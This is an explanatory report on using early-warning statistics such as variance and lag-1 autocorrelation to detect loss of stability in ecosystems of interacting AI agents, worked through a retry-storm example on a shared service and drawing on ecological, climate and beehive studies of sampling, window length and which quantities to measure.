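# Data needed to detect instability in ecosystems of fast-acting AI agents

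## Agent ecosystems, instability and warning indicators

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions as well as producing text, and it is now usually built around a language model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the model developer Anthropic, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. An agent ecosystem is a population of agents, under different operators, that affect one another through messages, markets or shared services. An operator is the company or person that runs an agent and holds its records.

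No operator designs the whole ecosystem, and understanding each agent may not be enough to understand how the ecosystem behaves. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of the parts and nobody could deduce it from the parts individually. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that when many agents share one foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which companies build products) and their actions interact, population-level risk matters more than the risk of any single deployment.

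Stability here means a system's tendency to return to its usual state after a small disturbance. A system can lose much of that tendency while its averages still look normal. Ecologists and climate scientists have developed statistics that can, under some conditions, show this loss before the system fails.

### How fast the agents act

Trading programs act in microseconds to milliseconds. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) as the shortest interval the German exchange operator's equipment allows between a price message going out and an order coming back. In the busiest products, around ten trading firms reacted less than 43 nanoseconds above that minimum. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) covers races between fast traders, including the failed attempts that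 ordinary market data leave out. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and races occurred about once a minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index.

Language-model agents work on a timescale of seconds to minutes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. On average, an agent spent 4.3 minutes on a user request and made 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. At each step, Codex's model took an estimated 3.1 seconds to produce its first word. Anthropic reports that Claude Code works without interruption for a median of about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

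The software that these agents call can be far quicker. Tool calls in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected took from milliseconds to hours, and the 4% that took over a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. Many slow agents together can also produce fast traffic. A thousand agents that each call the same service once every five seconds send it 200 calls a second, or one every 5 milliseconds on average.

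### A shared service and its retries

Suppose that many operators' agents all call one service, such as a search tool. Requests wait in a queue, and an agent that gets no answer within a fixed time (the timeout) sends its request again. Small disturbances happen constantly, as when a few extra requests arrive together and the queue lengthens until the server works off the excess. The service's recovery time is how long such an excess takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Suppose it is 200 milliseconds.

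Large disturbances can end differently, because of the retries. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a much slower server that handles 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Its clients wait 9 seconds and retry up to three times. For 200 seconds the researchers raised the arrivals to 20 a second, then put them back to 9.5. The queue filled during the spike and was still full 600 seconds after it ended. The arithmetic is simple enough. Ninety waiting requests mean a nine-second wait, so beyond roughly that length the server spends its time on requests that the clients have already given up on and sent again. (The authors place the turn at queues of 65 to 100 requests, depending on which part of their analysis one reads.)

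Engineers call this a retry storm, which is a type of metastable failure. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) summarizes the prevailing account, in which a shock lasts long enough for a self-sustaining feedback loop to take hold. With retries, the service can settle into either of two states, a short queue or a full one. Without them, a full queue drains in a time proportional to its length, as long as arrivals stay below capacity.

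A warning of collapse makes sense only if the system has a second state to collapse into. Global Tipping Points' *Limitations* (2023), part of a research report on tipping points in climate and ecosystems, requires independent evidence that a system can tip before the warning statistics are used. Such evidence exists for services with retries, at least in models. Alvaro and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon Web Services, report that models of three servers or fewer could reproduce many of the problems they met in industry.

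### Critical slowing down, step by step

Let x be the length of the queue above or below its usual level. If nothing further disturbs it, x shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size:

dx/dt = −αx, which gives x(t) = x(0) · exp(−αt)

The constant α is the recovery rate. After a time 1/α the disturbance has shrunk to 1/e of its size, about 37%, so a recovery time of 200 milliseconds means that α is 5 per second. (A real queue follows this only roughly. It cannot be shorter than empty, for one thing.)

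*Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) explains the recovery rate, α, with the usual picture of a ball in a cup. Small knocks keep the ball moving, and the steeper the walls, the faster it rolls back to the bottom. As conditions worsen, the cup grows shallower, α falls towards zero and the ball takes longer to return, which is called critical slowing down. At the tipping point the cup has no bottom left, and the ball rolls away to another resting place. In the service, steadily growing load would flatten the cup, because the nearer arrivals come to capacity, the longer an excess takes to drain and the more retries each delay sets off.

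One could measure α directly by disturbing the system and timing its return. Global Tipping Points' *Temporal methods* (2023) explains why people seldom do: it takes a well-defined disturbance and a clear view of when the system is back at rest. The alternative is to use the small random knocks that arrive anyway. Adding them to the equation gives

dx = −αx dt + σ dB

where dB is random noise and σ its strength. Two statistics of x then depend on α in a known way, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, set out for an ocean current:

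variance = σ²/(2α)

lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−αΔt)

Variance measures how widely x strays from its usual level. Per unit of time, noise adds σ² to the variance and the pull back towards the usual level removes 2α times the variance, so it settles at σ²/(2α). Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next, taken a sampling interval Δt later. A fraction exp(−αΔt) of any deviation survives that interval, and the rest of the new value is noise independent of the old one. Both statistics rise when α falls. A statistic that people watch for this reason is called an indicator.

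How much they rise depends on how near the threshold is. In the commonest model of a tipping point, the fold, the resting state and the point of no return move together until they meet and vanish, and α is proportional to the square root of the distance that remains. For the 200-millisecond service, with a measurement every 100 milliseconds and noise of constant strength, the formulas give these values:

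| Share of the way to the threshold | Recovery rate α (per second) | Recovery time | Variance (start = 1) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 200 ms | 1 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 400 ms | 2 | 0.78 |
| 96% | 1 | 1 s | 5 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 2 s | 10 | 0.95 |

Three quarters of the way there, the variance has only doubled. Most of the signal arrives late.

The variance also contains σ, so it will rise if agents merely become more erratic, without any loss of stability. Autocorrelation does not contain σ, so Global Tipping Points advises looking for a rise in both. But according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), both can rise in a system with no tipping point nearby if the noise is correlated from one moment to the next and its character changes over time. Agents that all retry after the same timeout would plausibly produce such noise, because their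 calls would arrive in clumps. Global Tipping Points proposes computing the same indicators on whatever drives the system to see whether the rise was already there. This check carries over easily to agents, where the driver is the stream of incoming calls.

### The separation of time scales

The method assumes three speeds that lie far apart. The noise must be much faster than the recovery, and the recovery much faster than the change in conditions. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, give a version of this as an inequality between rates,

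drift of conditions ≪ slowest recovery rate ≪ all other recovery rates

and remark that there is no prior reason for it to hold in any given system. In the service, calls arrive every few milliseconds and recovery takes 200. Whether the last gap exists depends on how quickly the load grows.

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, tested how wide that gap has to be. They ran thousands of simulations of a system approaching a fold, along with control runs in which conditions stayed constant, and measured how well a rising trend in an indicator distinguished the two. Variance and autocorrelation over time had skill only when the system responded about ten times faster than conditions changed. With a badly chosen window (the stretch of data used to calculate one value of an indicator), the system could need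 to respond more than a hundred times faster. For the 200-millisecond service, this means, very roughly, that load must grow over at least 2 seconds, or more than 20 with a badly chosen window. These figures are optimistic because the simulated noise was weak and uncorrelated. The gap also narrows as the system nears the threshold, because it takes longer to recover.

### Failures that give no such signal

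Much of the research on these indicators, including *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), is limited to slow change and weak noise, but many collapses involve faster change or stronger noise.

A sudden shock is the clearest case. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) lists large outside disturbances among the causes of rapid change that no slowing down precedes. The simulated retry storm is an example. Nothing about the server was changing until the spike began, so α was constant and no indicator could have shown a trend. Because the same shock is more dangerous in a shallow cup, measuring α might still have helped the server's owners estimate how large a spike the service could take.

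Noise can tip a system without any outside shock when ordinary fluctuations happen to add up. Boettiger and colleagues cite a study of 25 abrupt climate changes in the last glacial period that found no slowing down in the ice-core record and attributed the changes to chance variation, though others have disputed that reading. Such noise-driven jumps become more likely as stability weakens. In the formula that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use, the average wait for a jump shrinks exponentially as the threshold nears, so a system approaching a tipping point will often jump before reaching it.

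Conditions can also change too fast for the system to keep up. In a model by Ashwin and colleagues, the resting state moves at a steady speed r and the system trails it by r/α, where α is the recovery rate. With α at 5 per second, a resting state that moves 10 units a second leaves the system 2 units behind. If the system cannot recover from that distance, it tips. The recovery rate stays constant in this model, so there is no slowing of recovery to detect. Similarly, a service that adds servers as load climbs may keep up with a rise that takes an hour but fail when the same rise takes ten seconds. According to Global Tipping Points, some failures of this kind do leave other signs, such as a quantity passing a known limit.

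Cascades, in which each failing part brings down others, pose a related problem. The second part may fail with the first or just after it, leaving little or no time to observe the second part's recovery slowing.

### Four questions about the data

Detecting the failures that do give a signal depends on the data recorded. Measurements must be frequent enough to catch the signal early. At one measurement a second, the healthy service's autocorrelation would be exp(−5), under 0.01, and sampling error would hide the early part of its rise. The measurement window must span many recovery times, but a longer window also includes more turnover (the replacement of agents, model versions or connections), which can itself shift σ or α. Analysts can space their measurements by clock time, at equal intervals, or by event time, after equal numbers of calls or equal volumes of activity.

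An observable is a quantity that someone measures, as opposed to the full state of the system. Queue length, waiting time and the share of calls that are retries are all observables of the same service. The choice of observable matters because, as Boettiger and colleagues warn, slowing down may appear in some variables of a system and not in others.

A vantage point is a place from which part of an ecosystem's activity is visible. A service's owner sees every call to that service but not what agents do elsewhere, and an operator sees only its own agents. Each has telemetry, the measurements that a running system sends out about its own activity. Telemetry may include traces, which are linked records of one task across several programs. A trace is made up of spans, each the record of a single step. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably group the separate requests of its customers' agents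 into sessions, so a model provider's view is also partial.

A warning must also come early enough to allow a response. Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the point after which action no longer helps. In the model of Alvaro and colleagues, cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second lets a full queue drain quickly, so a remedy exists. If growing load pushes the 200-millisecond service through the last quarter of its way to the threshold in ten seconds, a program that limits load automatically could act on a warning given at the start of those ten seconds, but an engineer who first has to read the alert probably could not.

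## How long and how often to sample, from simulated collapses

Window length is best measured in recovery times, because a window yields roughly one new piece of information per recovery time, however many measurements it holds. A one-minute window contains 300 recovery times for the service that recovers in 200 milliseconds, but only a sixtieth of one for a process that takes an hour to recover.

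### The error in a single window

Suppose an analyst takes n measurements, one every Δt, so that the window lasts T = nΔt. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of each indicator, assuming that conditions hold steady within the window and that measurements come much faster than recovery:

relative standard error of the variance = √(2/(αT))

standard error of the lag-1 autocorrelation = Δt · √(2α/T)

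The relative standard error of a variance estimated from n independent measurements is √(2/n). Measurements taken within one recovery time largely repeat each other, so αT, the length of the window in recovery times, replaces n. A window of 30 recovery times gives a standard error of 26%, so the variances from two such windows will often differ by a third even when the service is healthy.

These are approximations for long records. *On Finite Time Span Estimators of Parameters for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2025), which studies the same equation for x, warns that such approximations can mislead when the record is only moderately long or the recovery is slow.

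### Detecting a halved recovery rate

When the service is three quarters of the way to its threshold, α has halved and the variance has doubled. An analyst compares a window from this period with an equally long one from healthy times. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen count a change as detectable when it exceeds q times the sum of the two standard errors, where q = 2 corresponds to about 95% confidence.

Let N be αT at the healthy recovery rate, and set the healthy variance to 1. The healthy window then has a standard error of √(2/N), or 1.41/√N. In the later window the variance is 2 and there are only half as many recovery times, so its standard error is 2 · √(4/N), or 4/√N. The variance has risen by 1, so the condition is

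1 > 2 · (1.41 + 4)/√N, which gives N > 117

For the autocorrelation, halving α produces a rise of about αΔt/2 when sampling is fast. The two standard errors are Δt√(2α/T) and Δt√(α/T), so the condition is

αΔt/2 > 2 · Δt · (1.41 + 1) · √(α/T), which gives αT > 93

Δt appears on both sides and cancels, because faster sampling makes the autocorrelation estimate more precise but shrinks the change to be detected by the same factor.

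For the service that recovers in 200 milliseconds, a window of 117 recovery times, the requirement for variance, lasts about 23 seconds, and a window of 93 lasts about 19. For a process that recovers in an hour, the variance requirement is almost five days.

Adding the two standard errors is stricter than the usual test for a difference, which would need only about 72 recovery times for variance. The stricter rule also limits misses. Suppose the healthy value is well known, the alarm line lies two standard errors above it, and the weakened value lies two of its own standard errors above the line. Then about one healthy window in forty will cross the line, and about one weakened window in forty will not.

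Earlier detection requires much longer windows. The variance window has to be about two and a half minutes long when α has fallen by a fifth, which is 36% of the way to the threshold, and about ten minutes when α has fallen by a tenth. Waiting shortens the required window only up to a point, because slower recovery leaves fewer independent samples in each window. The same formula gives a variance window of about 15 seconds at 96% of the way to the threshold and 21 seconds at 99%.

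### Where faster sampling stops helping

Δt cancels only while it is well below the recovery time. Coarser sampling calls for the exact standard errors: √((1 − ρ²)/n) for the autocorrelation ρ, and √(2(1 + ρ²)/((1 − ρ²)n)) for the variance in relative terms. (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen print 1 + ρ⁴ in the second of these in their preprint, but their own derivatives lead to 1 + ρ². The two agree when sampling is fast.) Under the same detection rule, the 200-millisecond service needs these windows:

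| One measurement every | Window for variance | Measurements in it | Window for autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 23 s | 11,700 | 19 s |
| 20 ms | 23 s | 1,170 | 20 s |
| 100 ms | 24 s | 243 | 27 s |
| 200 ms | 27 s | 134 | 42 s |
| 400 ms | 35 s | 88 | 1 min 49 s |
| 1 s | 73 s | 73 | 47 min |

Sampling every 2 milliseconds instead of every 20 produces ten times the data but shortens the window needed for variance or autocorrelation by no more than about a second. Sampling once a second makes autocorrelation unusable but only triples the window for variance. A sensible sampling interval is therefore between a tenth and a half of the healthy recovery time, and an operator who has only less frequent samples should rely on variance.

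Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, whose ocean data were monthly, also found variance the better of the two. At the point where a 50-year window was enough for variance, autocorrelation needed about 75 years. (Part of that gap comes from their fast-sampling approximation, and the exact formulas narrow it.)

*Mean Reverting Portfolios via Penalized OU-Likelihood Estimation* (2018) shows the same pattern in a simulated series with a known recovery rate. Over 100 units of time, measuring every 0.01 units instead of every 0.1 did not change the error in the estimated rate. Extending the record to 500 units, with measurements every 0.1, reduced the error considerably. In the 1980s, the economists Perron and Shiller had reported a similar result in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*. They found that the power of two standard tests for a pull back towards the average depended more on the time the data spanned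 than on the number of observations.

Faster sampling does improve one estimate, that of the noise strength σ. In the 2018 test, the error in this estimate fell markedly when the number of measurements increased tenfold. A good estimate of σ helps distinguish a loss of stability from agents merely becoming more erratic.

Measuring human balance provides a physical example of oversampling. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) point out that 30 seconds of data are enough to judge how well a person keeps their balance, because the body's corrections take about a third of a second. Thirty seconds therefore cover about 90 corrections, close to the number derived above for autocorrelation. The equipment in their example records at 1,000 Hz, which they call overkill because the body does not respond within a millisecond.

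Oversampling can also do harm. Real measurements contain some error of their own, such as rounding or badly synchronized clocks, and this error is new at each measurement. Holý and Tomanová (2018), in *Estimation of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process Using Ultra-High-Frequency Data*, worked out what happens to an analyst who ignores it. In the notation used here,

apparent recovery rate = α + (1/Δt) · ln(1 + v)

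where v is the variance of the measurement error divided by the true variance of x. Suppose v is 1% and α is 5 per second. Sampling every 100 milliseconds gives an apparent rate of 5.1, which is harmless. Every 10 milliseconds gives 6, and every millisecond gives 15, so the service seems to recover in 67 milliseconds instead of 200. If the measurement error grows while the service weakens, it can hide part of the slowing. Holý and Tomanová's simplest remedy is to compare the covariance (correlation before scaling by the variance) one step apart with that two steps apart, because independent measurement errors affect neither.

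### What the simulated collapses add

The derivation compares two periods of steady conditions. In a real approach to a tipping point, conditions keep changing, and analysts usually look for a trend across overlapping windows. They measure the trend with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of values in a series and ranges from −1 (always falling) to 1 (always rising).

Van der Bolt and colleagues tested this on a model of an overharvested resource. They ran it to collapse 100 times at each setting, kept the last 2,500 points before each collapse and used windows half that long. They counted a trend as significant only if it exceeded 97.5% of the trends in artificial series that had the same variance and mix of slow and fast fluctuations but did not approach a threshold. About 40% of runs showed a significant trend in the slowest system they plotted, compared with about 90% in the fastest,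 which responded five times as quickly.

The slow system was at a disadvantage because its windows contained a fifth as many recovery times and conditions changed five times faster relative to its response. A second experiment kept the response fixed and varied the speed of change. The share of runs showing a significant trend rose from 60% to 68%, depending on the indicator, at the fastest change to 100% at an eighth of that speed. Because the sampling interval was fixed, faster change also meant fewer points, but van der Bolt and colleagues found the same pattern when they equalized the number of points.

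Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time series length and resolution*, simulated animal populations under growing harvest and concluded that a warning requires a record of at least five to ten generations. Sampling four times per generation did little better than sampling once every two generations.

The difference lies mostly in the test. Arkilanian and colleagues counted any τ above zero as a signal. By chance, τ is above zero in about half of stable populations, and each of these would be a false alarm. They measured misses but not false alarms, and reported a high miss rate of between 40% and 61% at every sampling rate. A note to their results defines this rate as misses divided by detections, which would mean that 28% to 38% of the collapses went unnoticed. That is still poor for such a lenient test. Because the method performed poorly at every sampling rate, it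 is hard to conclude from these results that resolution makes no difference.

Five to ten generations is also very short when measured in recovery times. With the growth rate in their model, an unharvested population recovers in two generations, so ten generations are only five recovery times, less than a twentieth of the 117 derived above. Laboratory data support this. In 45 cultures of a single-celled predator whose food the experimenters gradually cut, variance and autocorrelation mostly gave no warning in records of 10 to 12.5 generations. Adding the predators' average body size to these indicators produced a consistently positive trend. But the food shortage probably reduced body size directly, so body size may reflect the pressure on the population more than its stability.

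Other studies confirm that a positive trend proves little. Li (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, applied a test for rising variance to the four time steps before a simulated shift. The test gave a positive result in 73% to 74% of runs whether the shift was small or ten times larger, and Li suspects that it was detecting noise. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, showed that longer windows inflate τ because neighbouring windows then share most of their data. When each window covers half the record, four in ten series exceed a τ that only one in ten exceeds with short windows.

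Chen and colleagues also thinned 400 simulated records from 20,000 points to 2,000, 200 and 100. The upward trend in variance was still present at 2,000 points but not at 200. By their model's equations, the recovery rate fell by only about a seventh during a run. A change that small is hard to detect with coarse sampling, so larger changes may be detectable with fewer points. Chen and colleagues note that removing the slow drift in the average also becomes harder with few points.

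A strong trend can also mislead. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) reports that τ can come close to 1 when noise grows stronger but no tipping point is near. Near a threshold, variance should accelerate along a known curve, so the paper's method checks whether that curve fits the data much better than a straight line. With 100 measurements at each of up to 50 levels of pressure on the system, the method gave the alarm before the threshold in all 100 simulated approaches to a fold, although its estimates of where the threshold lay were rough. An operator could try this on a service whose load it records, with load as the pressure.

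### Judging a dataset in advance

An analyst can find out beforehand whether a given record can support a warning. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, fit two models to the data, one with constant stability and one in which the system drifts towards a fold. They simulate 500 records from each, with the same length and spacing as the original, and compute the indicator's trend in all 1,000. If the two sets of trends overlap heavily, the indicator can't distinguish a failing system from a healthy one with that much data.

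They applied this to three records and compared the trend in variance with a likelihood method, which asks directly how much better the second model fits than the first:

| Record | Points | Collapses caught at 5% false alarms: variance | The same: likelihood | False alarms at 90% caught: variance | The same: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
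| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

In the two real records, the variance trend caught 5% of collapses, no better than a test that ignored the data and raised an alarm 5% of the time. The 121 points in the ice-core record were useless for the variance trend but sufficient for the likelihood method, so the amount of data a warning needs depends on the method. The likelihood scores are a best case because the simulated records came from the same models that the method fits. Boettiger and Hastings also give an example of a stable simulated system whose autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7 by chance.

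The procedure can be used to design monitoring as well as to analyze old data. An operator who has measured a service's recovery time can simulate the service with different sampling intervals, window lengths and rates of load growth, and see which combinations work before building anything. If the service is fast, the operator can also count false alarms in thousands of real windows from quiet periods, which ecologists can seldom do.

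### What high speed changes

The requirements above are ratios rather than minimum durations in seconds, so a system that recovers in milliseconds can meet them within a minute. The hardest ratio to meet is between the window and the approach to the threshold. If a window may cover no more than a tenth of that approach, the 200-millisecond service needs its load to grow over about four minutes, or around 1,200 recovery times. Clarke and colleagues began to see some skill at a separation of only tenfold, because they measured average performance over thousands of runs, whereas an operator has to judge a single run. A process that recovers in an hour would need an approach lasting seven weeks. Slower systems need even longer. In simulated beehives, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports detectable signals only after about 1,600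 days.

An experiment on a fast physical system supports this. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) heated a wire mesh inside a one-metre air duct until the air began to oscillate violently, and recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillation began, but variance rose almost at its onset. When they raised the heater's voltage faster, the warning came later, and they expect that at very fast rates it would leave too little time to act.

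Speed does create one statistical problem, the large number of tests. A day contains about 3,700 windows of 23 seconds. With the alarm line two standard errors above the healthy value, the service's owner would get around a hundred false alarms a day. Raising the line to four standard errors cuts false alarms to fewer than one a day, by a rough calculation, and lengthens the window only to about 37 seconds. This assumes the healthy value is known precisely, but a single quiet day of records is enough to estimate it to within about 0.2%.

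Instability is likely to be harder to detect among slower language-model agents. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues studied took an average of 4.3 minutes per request, so a disturbance that spreads through several rounds of requests could easily take an hour to fade. Detecting a halved recovery rate would then take two windows of nearly five days each, even if every underlying service recovers in milliseconds. A new model version could cut either window short.

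## Choosing what to measure, from beehives to sensor networks

A record that is long and dense enough can still give no warning if it tracks the wrong quantity. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* examines this problem in honey bee colonies, which can collapse within one or two years when the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* infests them. The paper sets three conditions for a useful warning: critical slowing down must be able to occur before a collapse, be detectable in the available data, and distinguish the colonies that will collapse from those that will survive.

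### Three tests on beehives

Whether slowing down can occur depends on how a colony collapses. The researchers analyzed three mathematical models in which foraging bees die at a slowly rising rate. In all three, the colony shrinks as the death rate rises and reaches zero at a critical value. Mathematicians call this a transcritical bifurcation. In a fold, the healthy state vanishes while it is still some distance from the collapsed one, whereas here it shrinks until the two meet. Recovery slows before both, so the models meet the first condition. (A single bee's health may also be able to tip, but any reliable measurement of it kills the bee.)

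To find out how much data would show the slowing, the researchers simulated one of the models at ten death rates, each closer to the critical value than the last. They recorded up to 10,000 days at each rate and thinned the records to one measurement every 0.1 to 200 days. Then they tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one death rate to the next. With 365 days at each rate, no sampling interval gave a lasting significant trend. Trends became significant after about 1,600 days if measurements were less than 100 days apart.

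A year was too short because the colony in the model recovers slowly and its recovery rate changes little. The rate falls from 0.078 to 0.056 per day across the ten simulations, a drop of only 28%. At these rates, a disturbance takes 13 to 18 days to fade, so a year contains only 20 to 28 recovery times. Because the simulations needed 1,600 days at each of the ten death rates, collecting the same data from a real colony would take about 44 years of slowly worsening conditions.

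The last test used real hives in northern Italy, where experimenters in 2018 treated five colonies against mites and left five infested. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the infested ones collapsed. A probe in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. The number of bees was much harder to follow. About once a month, an observer counted the sections of comb that bees covered at sunset.

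The researchers measured how steadily each indicator rose (or, for mean temperature, fell) and scored how well this separated the two groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means the indicator points the wrong way.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
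| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.19, so none of these results differs clearly from chance. Mean temperature does no better as an alarm. With the threshold that best separated the groups in the 20-minute data, the alarm eventually went off in all ten hives, at a median date of 20 September in the infested hives and 23 September in the treated ones.

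Still, the mean would be expected to do slightly better than the other indicators, because in a transcritical collapse the colony shrinks steadily as it approaches the threshold, so its size is already a warning. Variance and autocorrelation need a long record and noise without much memory, and the temperature fluctuations in these hives had a lot of memory from the start. But a falling mean can also be a false alarm, because healthy hives cool in autumn too.

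Temperature was also a poor proxy for the number of bees. In several hives, the temperature stayed steady from August to October while the number of bees fell. In some, it then dropped while the number of bees held steady or rose. This is likely because bees regulate the temperature, keeping the nest near 35 °C in summer. A quantity that feedback holds constant may change little until the regulation fails.

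### How stable fluctuations mask a warning

Even a quantity that does respond to the loss of stability may respond too weakly. A system with many variables can lose stability in just one direction, meaning one particular combination of those variables. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, work out what happens when someone measures a different combination. Let X be the system's position along the failing direction and Y its position along a direction that stays stable. A measurement Z at an angle θ to the failing direction mixes the two:

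Z = cos θ · X + sin θ · Y

Because X and Y fluctuate independently, their variances add:

Var(Z) = cos²θ · Var(X) + sin²θ · Var(Y)

Near a fold, Var(X) grows without limit while Var(Y) stays constant, so Var(Z) must also grow eventually unless θ is exactly 90°. But a large constant term hides this growth until the system is very close to the threshold, an effect Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen call masking.

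Suppose the owner of the service that recovers in 200 milliseconds records only the total response time, which is the sum of the time a call waits in the queue, X, and the time the search takes, Y. X and Y count equally, so θ is 45° and cos²θ and sin²θ are both ½. Suppose also that search time depends on the mix of easy and hard queries and varies three times as widely as waiting time does in a healthy service. If the healthy Var(X) is 1, then Var(Y) is 9 and Var(Z) is ½ · 1 + ½ · 9 = 5. When the service is three quarters of the way to the threshold, Var(X) has doubled to 2, but Var(Z) has risen only 10%, to ½ · 2 + ½ · 9 = 5.5.

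| Share of the way to the threshold | Variance of waiting time (start = 1) | Variance of response time (start = 1) | Autocorrelation of waiting time | Autocorrelation of response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 2 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 5 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 10 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

(The autocorrelations assume a measurement every 100 milliseconds and a query mix whose fluctuations also fade in 200 milliseconds.)

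The variance of response time doubles only when the load is 99.2% of the way to the threshold. At three-quarters of the way, the variance has risen by 10%, and detecting that rise would take a window of about 13 minutes, by the same rule that gave 23 seconds for waiting time. That is too long if the load reaches the threshold within a few minutes.

Masking also makes the threshold look further away than it is. In a fold, the remaining distance is proportional to 1/Var(X)². An analyst who treated response time as waiting time would see the variance rise by a factor of 1.9 and conclude that 1/1.9², or 28%, of the distance remained, when the true figure was 1%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that this error always overestimates the remaining distance, and they warn against taking the lack of a signal as evidence of safety.

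In this example, the owner can easily fix the problem by recording waiting time and search time separately. Averaging over many calls would also remove most of the masking if search times were unrelated from one call to the next, but it wouldn't help if the mix of queries changed as slowly as the queue does.

Some quantities give no warning, however close the system is to its threshold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also model a system with inertia, such as a heavy ball that keeps rolling after a push. The variance of its position grows without limit as the threshold nears, but the variance of its speed stays the same. Negahbani, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?*, found something similar in a model of a fishery with young prey, adult prey and predators. An earlier study had found no signal in the adults or the predators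 and had concluded that such warnings are not universal. Negahbani and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a signal from the adult population, because it does not jump at the tipping point. The predator population does jump, and its fluctuations did grow, though only shortly before the threshold.

### Choosing which nodes to watch

In a network, choosing what to measure includes choosing where to measure it. The parts of a network are called nodes, and sentinel nodes are the few that an observer monitors as a proxy for the rest.

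MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, simulated networks in which every node has a low and a high resting state and pushes its neighbours upwards. As the links grow stronger, the nodes switch from low to high, often in several batches. The researchers chose as sentinels the five unswitched nodes whose neighbours' states had the largest sums, since these nodes receive the strongest push and are likely to switch next. Indicators from the sentinels rose towards the next switch at least as consistently as indicators from the whole network of roughly 100 nodes, while indicators from five random nodes were of no use. For the average standard deviation, Kendall's τ, which measures this consistency, was 0.87 with the sentinels and about 0.8 with all nodes.

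The best sentinel nodes depend on the kind of failure. When MacLaren and colleagues started the nodes in the high state and weakened the links, the nodes with the least input switched first and gave the best warning, while those with the most input gave no warning. The best set also changes after each batch of nodes switches. When the links were unknown, choosing the five nodes with the largest fluctuations worked about as well, but much less well if they were chosen from only ten measurements per node.

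Ecologists have a method that needs only a map of the links between species. It uses control theory to find a smallest set of plants and pollinators from which one could infer changes in all the others. MacLaren and colleagues note that when a network fails in stages, the method correctly predicts the final collapse but tends to miss the first species to collapse. It also tends to select species with few links, which fits their own result for networks that start in the high state.

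Ghadami, Chen and Epureanu (2020), in *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts*, borrow a technique that engineers use to find how structures vibrate. They use natural fluctuations and responses to small disturbances to estimate the direction in which the system recovers most slowly, then rank locations by how strongly they take part in it. The method uses neither a map nor a model. The ranking amounts to looking for the measurements with the smallest θ in the masking formula.

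Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, tested whether a few sentinels can warn that a network is about to synchronize. The nodes each repeat a cycle at their own pace and influence one another's timing, and they fall into step when that influence becomes strong enough. Kato and Masuda watched ln N of a network's N nodes, rounded down, and raised an alarm with Masuda's test, which checks whether an indicator rises along an accelerating curve. The table gives the share of 900 simulated transitions that they detected in advance.

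| Nodes watched | Each node's own fluctuations | Average synchrony among the watched nodes | Variance of that synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selected by behaviour, at 90% of the critical strength | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Selected by behaviour, at 50% of the critical strength | 88% | 56% | 2% |
| Most links | 91% | 76% | 5% |
| Random | 82% | 38% | 2% |
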